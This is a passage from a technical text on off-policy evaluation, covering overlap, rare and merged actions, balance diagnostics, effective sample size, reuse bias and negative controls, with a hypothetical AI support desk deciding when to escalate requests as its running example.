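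Recent work suggests that the choice between weighting and modelling matters little when the logging policy ignored the covariates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Balancing Weights and Augmentation in Covariate-adjusted Analyses with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, studied randomised medical trials that measure the time until an event. They proved that calibration weights, estimated propensities and regression adjustment give estimates that differ negligibly in large samples. The gain over an unadjusted analysis is larger when the covariates predict the outcome better. In small samples, the standard errors can be too small and produce false positives. A desk that escalated a random 2% of all requests would be in a similar position to these trials.

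The choice matters more when overlap is weak. In *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) start from any set of weights that sum to 1 and correct them with a ridge regression. They choose the ridge penalty to minimise the estimated error for the target cases. This error includes both the remaining imbalance and the noise from uneven weights.

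Their experiments on gene activity in single cells had 500 covariates and 48 control profiles for each comparison. Standard balancing weights concentrated on a few controls and barely reduced the underlying imbalance. For every weighting method they tried, the correction reduced the error in most comparisons where overlap was weak. But the correction assumes that the outcome is linear in the chosen functions, with many small effects of similar size, so it does not correct for a missing squared term. Their theory also shows that the error may never disappear if the number of covariates grows with the size of the log and the target cases remain very different from the logged ones.

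Zhu adds outcome predictions to the method that fits a smooth curve to the propensities. The resulting estimator is not doubly robust, but in Zhu's experiments it had lower variance than existing estimators and kept bias low. The lower variance may be worth the loss of double robustness when the propensities are known, because there is then little need for protection against errors in them.

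## Rare actions and action groups of unequal size

A log of 10,000 requests can contain very little data on escalation. The target policy would escalate 30% of the desk's requests, but the estimate for those requests comes from only 125 logged escalations, with three harms among them. One more harm among the 25 high-risk escalations would raise the estimated harm rate for the whole desk from 1.35% to 1.55%. The standard error of the 1.35% estimate is about 0.38 percentage points.

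With so few harms, exact intervals are safer than the normal approximation. They contain every harm rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the recorded one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

| Escalations | Harms | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-risk | 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| High-risk | 2 in 25 | −2.6% to 18.6% | 1.0% to 26.0% |

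The normal intervals include negative harm rates, which are impossible, and their upper ends are too low. They are symmetric, but a count that can't fall below zero has a skewed distribution when its average is one or two. The formula also computes the standard error from the same few harms, so a log with too few of them gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the true rate for medium-risk escalations were exactly 1%, 37% of logs would show no harm in 100 escalations, and the normal interval would run from zero to zero. The nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate in only 63% of logs.

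The same thing can happen to the estimate for the whole desk. If the recorded rates are the true ones, there is a 4.6% chance that none of the 125 escalations ends in harm. The analyst would then report a harm rate of 0.70%, with an interval from 0.5% to 0.9%, when the true rate is 1.35%.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with age-adjusted rates of rare diseases. In 1997, Fay and Feuer published a method for those rates that uses the gamma distribution. It gives the desk an interval of 0.7% to 2.6%, compared with 0.6% to 2.1% from the normal approximation. The logged rate of 2.63% is just above the new interval, so the case for the target policy is weaker than under the normal approximation.

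### More covariates, less overlap

When an action has few records, each added covariate makes exact balance harder to achieve. Nonnegative weights can balance the covariate means exactly only if the target means lie inside the convex hull of the records, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Suppose the covariates are continuous and the 25 high-risk escalations come from a distribution that is symmetric around the target means, which is the most favourable case. The probability that exact balance is possible is then over 99.9% for 5 covariates, 85% for 10, 15% for 15 and less than 0.1% for 20, by a theorem that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962.

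*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a stricter test by King and Zeng, which requires every case to lie inside the other group's hull. The test is hard to pass with even a moderate number of covariates.

A larger log would fix this shortage of records but not a lack of overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that the usual assumptions of overlap and no hidden confounding are hard to satisfy together. Recording more covariates makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the action easier to predict, until for some cases the prediction is nearly certain.

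They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. Let $\mu_{1k}$ and $\mu_{0k}$ be the means of covariate $k$ among escalated and answered requests. One form of their bound for $p$ covariates is

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p|\mu_{1k}-\mu_{0k}|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma_1\rVert\,B}{p}},$$

where $\lVert\Sigma_1\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix among escalated requests. It is large when the covariates are strongly correlated. The number $B$ depends on $\eta$ and on the share of requests that the desk escalated, but not on $p$.

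The desk escalated 125 of its 3,000 medium- and high-risk requests. If each had a chance of escalation between 2% and 98%, $B$ is 1.13. For uncorrelated covariates with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference can be at most 0.53 with 4 covariates and 0.11 with 100. With 100, strict overlap therefore holds only if escalated and answered requests are nearly alike on most covariates. If tone, length, account age and dozens of other clues each shift the decision a little, the shifts add up, and the system almost never escalates some requests.

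Strict overlap is easier to satisfy when the covariates mostly duplicate one another, or when only a few of them influence the action. Giving every action a fixed minimum probability above zero guarantees strict overlap, however many covariates the log contains.

Dropping the cases without overlap can discard most of the data. If a classifier could tell escalated requests from answered ones with an error rate of 0.5%, a result from D'Amour and colleagues implies that at most a quarter of the requests have a propensity between 2% and 98%. They suggest looking for ways to remove information from the covariates instead. For example, an analyst can leave out a covariate that predicts the action but has no bearing on the outcome, such as which server processed the request.

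### Rare by chance or by rule

An action may be missing from a log for some kinds of cases by chance or because a rule excludes it. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives a medical example of a rule. Heart failure rules out a common class of painkillers, so if no patients with heart failure receive them, those patients' records can't show how the drugs would have worked. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish "deterministic" overlap, which concerns what is possible, from "stochastic" overlap, which concerns what appears in the sample. Only gaps left by chance close as the log grows. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) notes that until then both kinds of gap cause similar practical difficulties, because a model has to predict outcomes for cases unlike any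 in its training data.

An analyst can often tell which kind of gap it is. Suppose 40 medium-risk requests concern dead customers' accounts and the desk escalated none of them. If each request had a 4% chance of escalation, that would happen 20% of the time. If there were 400 such requests, the probability of no escalations would be below one in ten million, and the analyst should look for a rule in the code.

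Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't show when the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy would take. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, show that the resulting bias is the total expected outcome of all such actions. If a rule had kept every high-risk request with the AI, the desk's estimate would be 0.95% instead of 1.35%, because 500 dangerous requests would contribute nothing. When the outcome is a harm, this bias always makes the target policy look safer than it is.

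A regression can hide the gap in another way. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) describes a hypothetical prenatal programme that only specialised hospitals adopted. A regression that adjusts for hospital type finds no effect on infant deaths. The result appears to apply to all hospitals, but it comes entirely from the specialised ones.

### Borrowing within an action group

When an action is rare but possible, the simplest remedy is to allow its group a looser tolerance. Chance alone moves a covariate's average by about 0.2 standard deviations in a random group of 25 records, but by about 0.01 in a group of 6,900. A tolerance that the AI-answered group easily meets may therefore require extreme weights on the escalations. Loosening it assumes that harm changes little with the covariates left unbalanced. The resulting bias depends on how much traffic the group represents,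 not on how many records it has, so a loose tolerance for 125 escalations that represent 3,000 requests could still noticeably bias the estimate.

Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, match every single covariate exactly and loosen the balance only for combinations. Write $D_k(w)$ for the list of differences between the weighted log and the target in the number of cases with each combination of $k$ covariate values. The weights solve

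$$\min_{w\ge0}\ \sum_iw_i^2+\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\lVert D_k(w)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_1(w)=0.$$

When $\lambda_k$ is very large, the method matches each covariate separately, without regard to combinations. As $\lambda_k$ approaches zero, it pushes the weights towards matching every combination. At intermediate values, the propensity model implied by the weights shrinks its coefficients for combinations towards zero, so its estimate for a combination with few observations draws on data from others that share some of its values. A multilevel logistic regression also shrinks its coefficients, but its penalty controls how well the model predicts the number of responses in each combination, which is only indirectly related to balance.

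In a poll of 2,062 people before the 2016 US presidential election, eight characteristics formed 12,347 possible combinations, and the combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Weights that matched each characteristic separately gave an effective sample size of 1,431. Multilevel weights achieved 95% of the possible improvement in balance on combinations, but reduced the effective sample size to 1,099.

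In the simulations, balancing pairs of characteristics reduced the typical error, but for combinations of three or four, the added variance outweighed the reduction in bias. The most accurate estimate came from balancing only single characteristics and correcting the result with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. These results favour a short balancing list and a flexible outcome model for a group as small as the desk's escalations, although a random forest can't learn much from three harms.

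The method assumes that combinations matter less than single covariates, which would be false in the earlier example of refund requests from new accounts.

### When merging hides a harm

An analyst can also enlarge a group by merging similar actions. The desk's log already does this, because "escalated to a person" covers many people. Merging makes the consistency assumption doubtful. Labrecque explains that hospitals that implement a programme badly still count as having used it, so their results may not show what the programme does when hospitals follow the protocol.

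Suppose that 20 of the 25 high-risk escalations went to refund specialists and 5 to general agents, with one harm in each group, and that the true harm rates are 5% and 20%. The desk has too few specialists for 500 requests, so the target policy would send all of them to general agents. The merged action has a harm rate of 8%, but the rate under the target policy would be 20%. The desk's overall harm rate would be 1.95%, not 1.35%.

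For two merged actions $a$ and $b$ in cases with the same covariates, the bias is

$$(s-t)(m_b-m_a),$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are their harm rates, and $s$ and $t$ are the shares of the merged action that go to $b$ under the logging and target policies. Here it is $(0.2-1)\times15=-12$ percentage points. Merging is harmless if the actions are equally harmful or if both policies mix them in the same proportions. Otherwise the bias remains however large the log grows. Saito and Joachims prove a general version that adds up such terms over every pair of merged actions.

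Keeping the actions separate removes the bias, but each general-agent record then has a weight of 100, so a single harm adds one percentage point to the desk's estimate. The high-risk part of the estimate then has a standard error of 0.89 points. Merging the actions reduces this to 0.27 but adds a bias of 0.60, which gives a typical error of 0.66. An analyst who wanted the smallest typical error would therefore merge the actions, but would then understate the harm in nearly every log.

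The 25 records can't show whether specialists are better. If all agents were equally good, at least one of the two harms would still occur among the general agents 37% of the time.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) keeps the merged weights and adds a model of the differences between the merged actions. The model only has to predict the right gap between their harm rates, even if the rates themselves are wrong. Suppose it predicts 0% for specialists and 15% for general agents. It then predicts 15% for the target policy and an average of 3% for the logged escalations, 5 points below the recorded 8%. Adding those 5 points to the 15% gives the correct 20%. If the model predicted a gap of 10 points, the same calculation would give 16%.

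The desk would have to learn the gap from other records, such as medium-risk escalations, and assume that it is the same for high-risk ones. In simulations with 1,000 actions in 50 groups and 3,000 records, this estimator's squared error was 19% of inverse-propensity weighting's and 25% of the doubly robust estimator's. Merging without the model often produced a large bias.

### Describing actions by their features

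A system that chooses among thousands of products or reply templates can't learn about each one separately. Saito and Joachims describe each action by features $e$, such as a product's category and price, and weight records by how often each policy produces those features:

$$w(x,e)=\frac{\sum_a p(e\mid x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x)}{\sum_a p(e\mid x,a)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Merging actions is the special case in which the only feature is the merged group's name. In the paper's toy example, the target policy takes one action 20% of the time and the logging policy never takes it. Other logged actions can have the same features, so every feature weight is defined, and the largest weight falls from 4 to 1.5.

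The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy produces every combination of features that the target policy could produce, and if actions affect the outcome only through those features. Analysts can rarely confirm the second condition from the log. Adding features makes that condition more plausible, but once the features uniquely identify each action, the weights become ordinary inverse-propensity weights.

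In simulations with 10,000 records, inverse-propensity weighting had 1.4 times the squared error of the feature-based estimator when there were 10 actions, and 12 times when there were 5,000. Leaving out some relevant features reduced the feature-based estimator's error further, because the drop in variance exceeded the added bias. On data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the estimator beat inverse-propensity weighting in about 80% of runs when an automatic procedure chose the features, but did no better than inverse-propensity weighting when it used all of them.

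In *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025) learn the features from the log to minimise the estimator's squared error, and let them depend on the case as well as the action. They report lower errors than earlier methods on one synthetic and one real dataset. But squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so features chosen this way could hide a harmful action just as merging does.

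### Actions that the log has never seen

A new action has no records. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a new combination of familiar features, such as a video thumbnail whose character type and title position have each appeared before, but never together. Its method chooses a policy rather than evaluating one, but evaluation through features needs similar assumptions. In the simplest version, the logging policy must have used each feature value in every kind of case, and the expected outcome must be a sum of contributions from the individual features. The paper relaxes the second condition by letting a few chosen features interact, provided that the log covers every combination of their values.

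Suppose the desk had logged three ways of handling medium-risk requests. The harm rate is 4% when the AI replies alone, 1% when a person replies alone, and 0.5% when a person replies and a colleague checks the reply. The target policy uses a new action, in which the AI drafts a reply and a person checks it. Its harm rate would be 3.5% if checking always removes half a percentage point, but 2% if checking halves the harm rate. Both assumptions fit the three logged actions, so we can't tell from the log which is right.

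In simulations by Kishimoto and colleagues, policies learned with their estimator got worse as interactions it did not account for became stronger. On data from a video app, a regression on features was no better than random choice at picking new videos.

Extrapolation is easier to defend when the feature is a number and the new value is close to the logged values. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a kernel to estimate the effect of price changes that the insurer had never offered. The estimates were reliable slightly outside the logged range but less accurate for large discounts and surcharges, where caps in the simulated market were more likely to apply.

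Logs from other places can also provide information about an action missing from the local log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* pools records from similar hospitals, countries or groups of users, some of which may have tried the action. It uses an outcome model to correct for differences between them, and the estimate is unbiased if the model gets those differences right. In a test on video-app data with about one local record per action, the squared error was roughly a seventh of the best competing method's. However, the test assumed that a given user's expected response to a video was the same everywhere, and varied only the mix of users and how videos were chosen. It therefore provides little evidence about places where the same action works differently.

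Suppose a sister desk had 60 harms in 1,000 high-risk escalations. Its harm rate is 6%, with a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, so using that rate would make the estimate look much more precise. But the first desk's 25 records are compatible with any rate from 1% to 26%, and they would be unlikely to show a difference even if its agents caused twice as much harm as the sister desk's.

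## Checking the weights before trusting the estimate

A solver returns weights even if the analyst gave it a poor list of functions to balance. Before using the weights, the analyst can check six things in order: how far each weighted action group is from its target, whether functions left off the list also balance, whether the balance carries over to other records, how large the largest weights are, how much information each action group retains, and how much single records affect the estimate. Only the last check needs the outcomes. Linden (2026), in *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting*, recommends judging balance without looking at the estimated effect, which stops an analyst from choosing weights based on the estimate they produce.

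### Standardised differences

Covariates come in different units, so analysts divide each difference by a standard deviation. For covariate $k$ in the group that received action $a$, with weights that sum to 1, the standardised mean difference is

$$d_{ak}=\frac{\big|\sum_{i:A_i=a}w_iX_{ik}-\bar X_{ak}\big|}{s_k},$$

where $\bar X_{ak}$ is the average over the cases in which the target policy would take action $a$, and $s_k$ is a standard deviation of the covariate.

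Medical studies usually compare the treated group with the untreated one, and $s_k$ is then the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. That comparison is wrong for most policies. At the desk, the target policy escalates different requests from the ones it sends to the AI, so with correct weights the mean risk score is 1.17 for escalations and 0 for AI answers. Software written for medical studies would report a difference of 4.4 standard deviations between these groups, even though the weights are correct.

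A significance test is a poor substitute because its result depends on the number of records, as *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) points out. With 25 equally weighted records, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of 1.25, which is not significant. With 6,900 records, a trivial difference of 0.03 gives 2.5, which is significant.

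Many analysts accept any difference below 0.1. Linden calls this cutoff a convention, not an empirically established boundary. The Meta paper describes 0.2 as perhaps the most common threshold and traces it partly to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called an effect of that size "small". A limit of 0.25 is also widespread. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, uses it as the largest initial difference that a study may correct by statistical adjustment.

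None of these thresholds accounts for how strongly a covariate affects the outcome. High-risk requests should make up 16.7% of the desk's weighted escalations. This yes-or-no covariate has a standard deviation of 0.37, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 3.7 percentage points. Harm after escalation is 7 points more common for high-risk requests than for medium-risk ones, so the estimated harm rate for escalated requests would be off by 0.26 points. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations would put it off by 0.65 points, almost a third of the 2.17% rate. If the weighted log has too few high-risk requests, the target policy looks safer than it is.

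Whether weights pass can also depend on which standard deviation the analyst uses. The earlier weights with a tolerance of 0.1 left the mean risk score 0.1 below its target. That difference is 0.17 standard deviations using the spread across all 10,000 requests, but 0.27 using the spread among the 3,000 target requests. The earlier bound on the bias avoids both problems because it translates each difference into its effect on the harm rate.

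### More than two actions

A system with twelve actions and forty covariates produces 480 of these differences, so a single number per covariate is convenient. Linden (2026), in *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?*, compared three candidates. Two are the mean and the maximum of the standardised differences over all pairs of groups. The third is Cohen's $f$,

$$f=\sqrt{\sum_jp_jd_j^2},$$

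where $d_j$ is the distance of group $j$'s mean from the overall mean, in standard deviations, and $p_j$ is the group's share of the records.

Linden simulated 96,000 datasets with three, four or six groups and measured how well each summary correlated with the bias in the estimated outcomes. The correlations were 0.93 for $f$, 0.94 for the mean difference and 0.92 for the maximum. Among correctly weighted datasets, they were 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78. When Linden added a squared term and an interaction to the outcome, they fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. The three summaries therefore predict bias about equally well, and all of them miss some of the bias from nonlinear outcomes.

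These summaries are on different scales. With two equal groups, $f$ is exactly half the standardised difference. In the simulations, it averaged 0.63 times the mean difference with three groups and 0.77 times with six. Linden's example is a health programme with 5,141 non-participants and two small groups of participants. Before weighting, a cost score had an $f$ of 0.065, a mean difference of 0.134 and a maximum difference of 0.201. An analyst who applied the 0.1 threshold to $f$ would have accepted an imbalance that exceeded it on the other two summaries. Cohen intended his benchmarks for $f$ (0.10, 0.25 and 0.40) for judging the size of effects, not balance.

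Linden also warns that $f$ gives little weight to small groups, a serious drawback when the rare action is the one in question. To use $f$ for a policy, an analyst would measure each $d_j$ from that action's own target. Suppose the desk's escalations are 0.25 standard deviations off target and the AI answers are exactly on target. Escalations are 2.25% of the log, so $f$ is only 0.04. Weighting each action by its share of the target policy's traffic instead, which is 30% for escalations, raises $f$ to 0.14.

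### Functions that were left off the list

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that balance checks are built into balancing weights, because the solver chooses the weights to balance the listed covariates. A table showing that those covariates balance therefore confirms only that the solver worked. The useful checks are on terms that were not on the list, namely squares and products of covariates and the shares of dangerous subgroups.

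The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) suggests treating a function of the covariates as if it were the outcome. No action can change a covariate recorded beforehand, so any estimated effect on it must be an error. The same test works for estimates of a policy's performance. High-risk requests are 5% of the desk's traffic under every policy, so an estimator that uses "was this request high-risk?" as the outcome should return 5%.

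The table shows the results of this test and several others for the earlier weights on the 225 escalations. The variance ratio is the weighted variance of the risk score divided by its variance among the target requests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The last two columns measure how evenly the weights are spread.

| Weights | Difference in mean score | Variance ratio | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Estimated high-risk share of traffic | Effective sample size | One over largest weight |
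|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.34 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 3.3% | 225 | 225 |
| Entropy, mean score matched | 0 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 10.2% | 137 | 73 |
| Minimum variance, mean score matched | 0 | 2.6 | 0.11 | 8.3% | 144 | 90 |
| All three shares matched | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0% | 124 | 120 |

Both sets of weights that matched only the mean score pass the standard check perfectly but fail the other balance tests. A common rule accepts variance ratios between 0.5 and 2. *Beyond the Mean* (Linden, 2026) traces this rule to simulations from 1973 in which regression adjustment became unreliable at about those values. The same paper extends the ratio to several groups by taking the root mean square of the differences in log variance. In its simulations, values below 0.10 were reasonably reassuring and values above about 0.30 generally indicated problems, though cut-offs based on the size of the bias were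 unstable with only 200 records.

Weights can also meet every usual threshold and still leave imbalance that could be reduced. Linden's guide to distributional checks gives an example from a programme for 5,907 heart-failure patients. Weighting reduced the standardised differences to 0.046 for a cost score and 0.034 for an illness score, with variance ratios of about 0.8 and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics below the proposed limit of 0.10. Permutation tests, which compare the observed gaps with those from randomly reshuffled group labels, still detected differences. Adding squared terms to the propensity model roughly halved the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, and the tests then detected no differences. The estimated effect changed little, from 0.112 to 0.124 hospital admissions per patient, so the remaining imbalance had not affected it much in this case.

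In Linden's simulations, the Anderson–Darling statistic was much better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov at detecting differences in the tails of a distribution, so it is a good choice when harm is concentrated among extreme cases. The permutation p-values are less reliable because they depend on how the analyst handles the weights during reshuffling.

### Balance on records the solver never saw

With 125 escalations and forty functions, a solver may achieve exact balance by fitting chance patterns in the log. To check for this, an analyst can split the log in half, fit the weighting function on one half and apply it to the other. Correct weights would roughly balance both halves, which is also the reasoning behind the bootstrap rule for choosing a tolerance.

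Some imbalance in the second half is normal. Suppose each half of the desk's log has 1,250 medium-risk requests, 50 of them escalated, and 250 high-risk requests. Of the 25 high-risk escalations, 15 fall in the first half and 10 in the second. Each high-risk escalation in the first half then gets a weight of 250/15, or 16.7. Applying the first half's weights to the second half's escalations gives a high-risk share of 11.8% instead of 16.7%, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. A split at least this uneven happens 42% of the time, so a fixed threshold of 0.1 would often reject a sound method. Repeating the split many times shows whether the imbalance averages out or persists in one direction.

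If the outcome depends only on the listed functions, exact balance on the original records removes the bias from the original estimate, even when the weights balance held-out records poorly. But weights that fit chance patterns in the log are less likely to balance functions the analyst forgot to list.

### Large weights and effective sample size

A record's weight shows how much its outcome could affect the estimate before anyone looks at it. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, one divided by the largest weight gives a rough count of usable records. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes this count as more conservative than the usual effective sample size because it depends only on the largest weight. For the desk's escalations, the count correctly ranks the fully matched weights above those that matched only the mean score, while the effective sample size reverses that order.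 The correct ranking is partly luck, since the equal weights score best on both measures but have the worst balance.

The effective sample size is more informative when calculated separately for each action than for the whole log. The desk's overall figure is 1,256, but the figure for escalations is only 124, and the high-risk part of the estimate is based on 25 records. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives an example in which the effective sample size was almost 98% of the original size in one group and only 48% in the other.

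*A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020) recommends that, among methods with similar balance, analysts choose the one that loses the least effective sample size. The choice depends on how they define balance. If they compare only the mean score, they would select the misleading minimum-variance weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives a safer way to interpret effective sample size, treating a low value as a symptom of trouble without assuming that a high value shows the weights work.

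Elvira and colleagues identify two more defects in the effective sample size. It is finite for any log, so it can't show that an estimator has infinite variance. It also ignores which cases the records cover, so a log with many equally weighted copies of one case would get the highest possible value. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) addresses the first defect by fitting a curve to the largest weights. If the curve's shape parameter exceeds 0.5, the tail is so heavy that the variance of the weights may be infinite, and the effective sample size is unreliable.

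### The influence of single records

In the last check, the analyst removes one record at a time, solves for the weights again and recomputes the estimate. The weights have to be solved again because the remaining records must take on the removed record's weight. If the analyst removes one of the two harmful high-risk escalations, the other 24 records represent the 500 requests, and the desk's estimate falls from 1.35% to 1.16%. Removing a harmless one instead raises the estimate to only 1.37%.

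When an estimate depends on three records, someone at the desk can audit it by reading the three conversations, confirming that the customers were worse off, and finding out why the requests went to a person. Reading a sample of the escalations recorded as harmless is just as important, because a single unnoticed harm would also change the estimate.

### How well the warnings work

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether an analyst can detect an unreliable estimate from the log alone. The target policies ranked people by a score and treated a fixed share at the top, as a company might with a limited number of discount offers. Li used one synthetic dataset, two standard test sets for causal inference and two marketing trials, and constructed logs from them under chosen logging policies. Each test combined a dataset, a target policy,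 a budget and a logging policy, and was repeated ten times. An estimate counted as a failure if its typical error in either direction exceeded 10% of the true or reference value.

Overlap depended on how often the logging policy took the target policy's actions. When both policies used the same score, making the logging policy more or less random had little effect, and the median effective sample size stayed between 52% and 56% of the log. Disagreement between the policies had a much larger effect. With the least random logging policies, the median was 56% of the log when the two policies shared a score, 42% when the logging policy used a different learned score and 19% when it used an unrelated one. Inverse-propensity weighting failed in 8%, 13% and 32% of cells respectively.

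Li gives a formula for the link. For a deterministic target policy, with $q(x)$ the logging policy's probability of taking the target's action in case $x$,

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\ \to\ \frac{1}{\mathbb E[1/q(X)]}.$$

With the desk's propensities, the formula gives 12.6%, which matches the 1,256 computed earlier.

Effective sample size can identify a risky log, but it is little help in deciding which policy to trust on that log. Across 540 cells, a randomly chosen failing cell had a smaller effective sample size than a randomly chosen successful one 85% of the time. But an analyst usually has a single log and several candidate policies. Within a single log, the correlation between effective sample size and error had a median of only −0.11 and the right sign in 58% of 450 logs. Li's cut-off of 36% also didn't carry over to other data.

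All those results used the exact propensities. Li then replaced them with estimates. "Warning accuracy" in the table is the probability that a failing cell has a smaller effective sample size than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of propensities | Failures of inverse-propensity weighting | Warning accuracy | Relative error, inverse-propensity | Relative error, doubly robust |
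|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.3% | 0.85 | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Boosted trees | 62.8% | 0.84 | 0.349 | 0.042 |
| Logistic regression | 46.3% | 0.54 | 0.137 | 0.036 |
| Same probabilities for every case | 37.2% | 0.05 | 0.219 | 0.036 |

In the last row, the warning is almost exactly backwards. For a deterministic target policy, the effective sample size as a share of the log is the proportion of records that agree with the policy times a measure of how even their weights are. A model that ignores the covariates makes the weights look even, so the share depends only on the proportion that agree. In Li's test, agreement was highest where the true propensities were most extreme, which is where a constant estimate of them is most wrong.

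Li didn't test balancing weights, but a short list of covariates to balance can cause the same false reassurance. If the list is empty, the desk's 225 escalations all get equal weight, and the effective sample size is 225, the highest possible.

The benchmark has other limits. Li synthesised every logging policy, and the propensities were unusually hard to estimate: the best model's estimates correlated only 0.30 with the true values. Simpler logging policies would probably lead to failure rates lower than the 37–63% reported. There were only two actions, treat or don't treat, at equal cost. A floor of 2% on the propensities kept every weight at or below 50, so the study did not test more extreme weights. One of the five datasets had at most 203 logged records.

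### Policies chosen from the same log

Good balance does not prevent bias if someone chose the target policy by looking at the same outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose medium-risk requests have a 4% harm rate whether a person or the AI handles them, and the desk's 100 medium-risk escalations cover ten topics with ten records each. An analyst designs a policy that escalates every topic with no recorded harm after escalation and leaves the rest to the AI. About two thirds of the topics will have no recorded harm by chance. The estimated harm rate for medium-risk requests under the new policy is then about 1.3%, but the true rate is still 4%.

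Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is a general problem. If a policy has the highest estimated value on a log, the inverse-propensity-weighted estimate from that log is, on average, at least as high as the policy's true value. Under mild conditions, even one small step of optimisation produces an overestimate. They also constructed cases in which the estimated value is arbitrarily high and the true value arbitrarily low.

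Li fitted policies to the evaluation data in eight problems with known effects, and the ordinary doubly robust estimator was too optimistic in all eight. Cross-fitting only the outcome model, a natural remedy, increased this bias by 16% to 36%. An outcome model trained on the same records partly fits their lucky outcomes, so its errors on them are small. A cross-fitted model leaves that luck in its errors, and the weighted correction adds it back into the estimate.

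Keeping the test records out of policy learning reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, though seven of the eight problems used the same people's covariates. The analyst learns the policy on part of the log, evaluates it on the rest, and repeats this for each part. Because this procedure evaluates several slightly different policies, it measures how well the learning method works, not the exact value of the policy that the desk would deploy. Li found no material optimism in three randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, but the ten-topic example shows that such outcomes do not prevent optimism when records are few.

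### Why balance can't rule out hidden confounding

Two desks can have identical logs and different policy values. At the first, chance decided which high-risk requests went to a person, and the harm rate after escalation is 8%. At the second, agents could decline requests and tended to avoid angry customers, whose tone nobody recorded. Angry customers sent half of the high-risk requests but only a tenth of those that agents accepted. If the harm rate after escalation is 26% for angry customers and 6% for calm ones, the accepted requests again have a harm rate of

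$$0.1\times26\%+0.9\times6\%=8\%.$$

The target policy would send every high-risk request to a person, and the second desk's rate would then be 16%. The policy value is 1.75% at the second desk and 1.35% at the first. Both desks have the same recorded covariates, actions and outcomes, so their weights, standardised differences and effective sample sizes are also the same. Every check so far would give the same result for both desks because it uses only the recorded data.

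### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

A negative-control outcome can sometimes reveal bias from hidden factors. The analyst repeats the main analysis with the negative control in place of the real outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid negative control: the action must not affect it, directly or indirectly, and the hidden factors that influence the real outcome must influence it too.

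The desk could use the customer's complaints from the month before the request as a negative control. Escalation can't affect earlier complaints, so their number is the same under every policy, and the weighted estimate should match the plain average over all 10,000 requests. Angry customers have probably complained more often, so the estimate would be too low at the second desk. The analyst has to leave these complaints off the balancing list for this check, because the weights balance listed functions whether or not there is hidden confounding. If the check fails, an obvious next step is to add the complaints to the list, but the desk then needs another negative control.

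Small groups limit what the test can detect. Suppose 12% of high-risk customers had complained. Even finding no complaints among the 25 who were escalated would happen by chance 4% of the time. Bots and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what will count as a null result, and anyone planning the test at this desk would have to acknowledge that it could detect only extreme confounding.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) applies negative controls to experiments on users simulated by a language model. The controls are questions about stable traits, such as demographics, that the intervention shouldn't change. If the answers differ between the experiment's arms, the model has simulated different kinds of users in each arm, so the arms differ in more than the intervention. According to the paper, traits only weakly related to the hidden differences will make the bias look smaller than it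 is.

*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, adds that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a null result. A failed check can also come from measurement error or missing data instead of confounding. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) offers another test for logs that cover several sites. It checks whether the way sites assign actions appears to depend on how outcomes arise there, which hidden confounding can cause. A failed check can expose an error, but no number of passed checks proves that a model is correct, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) argues about testing simulators.

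### Replaying changes whose results are known

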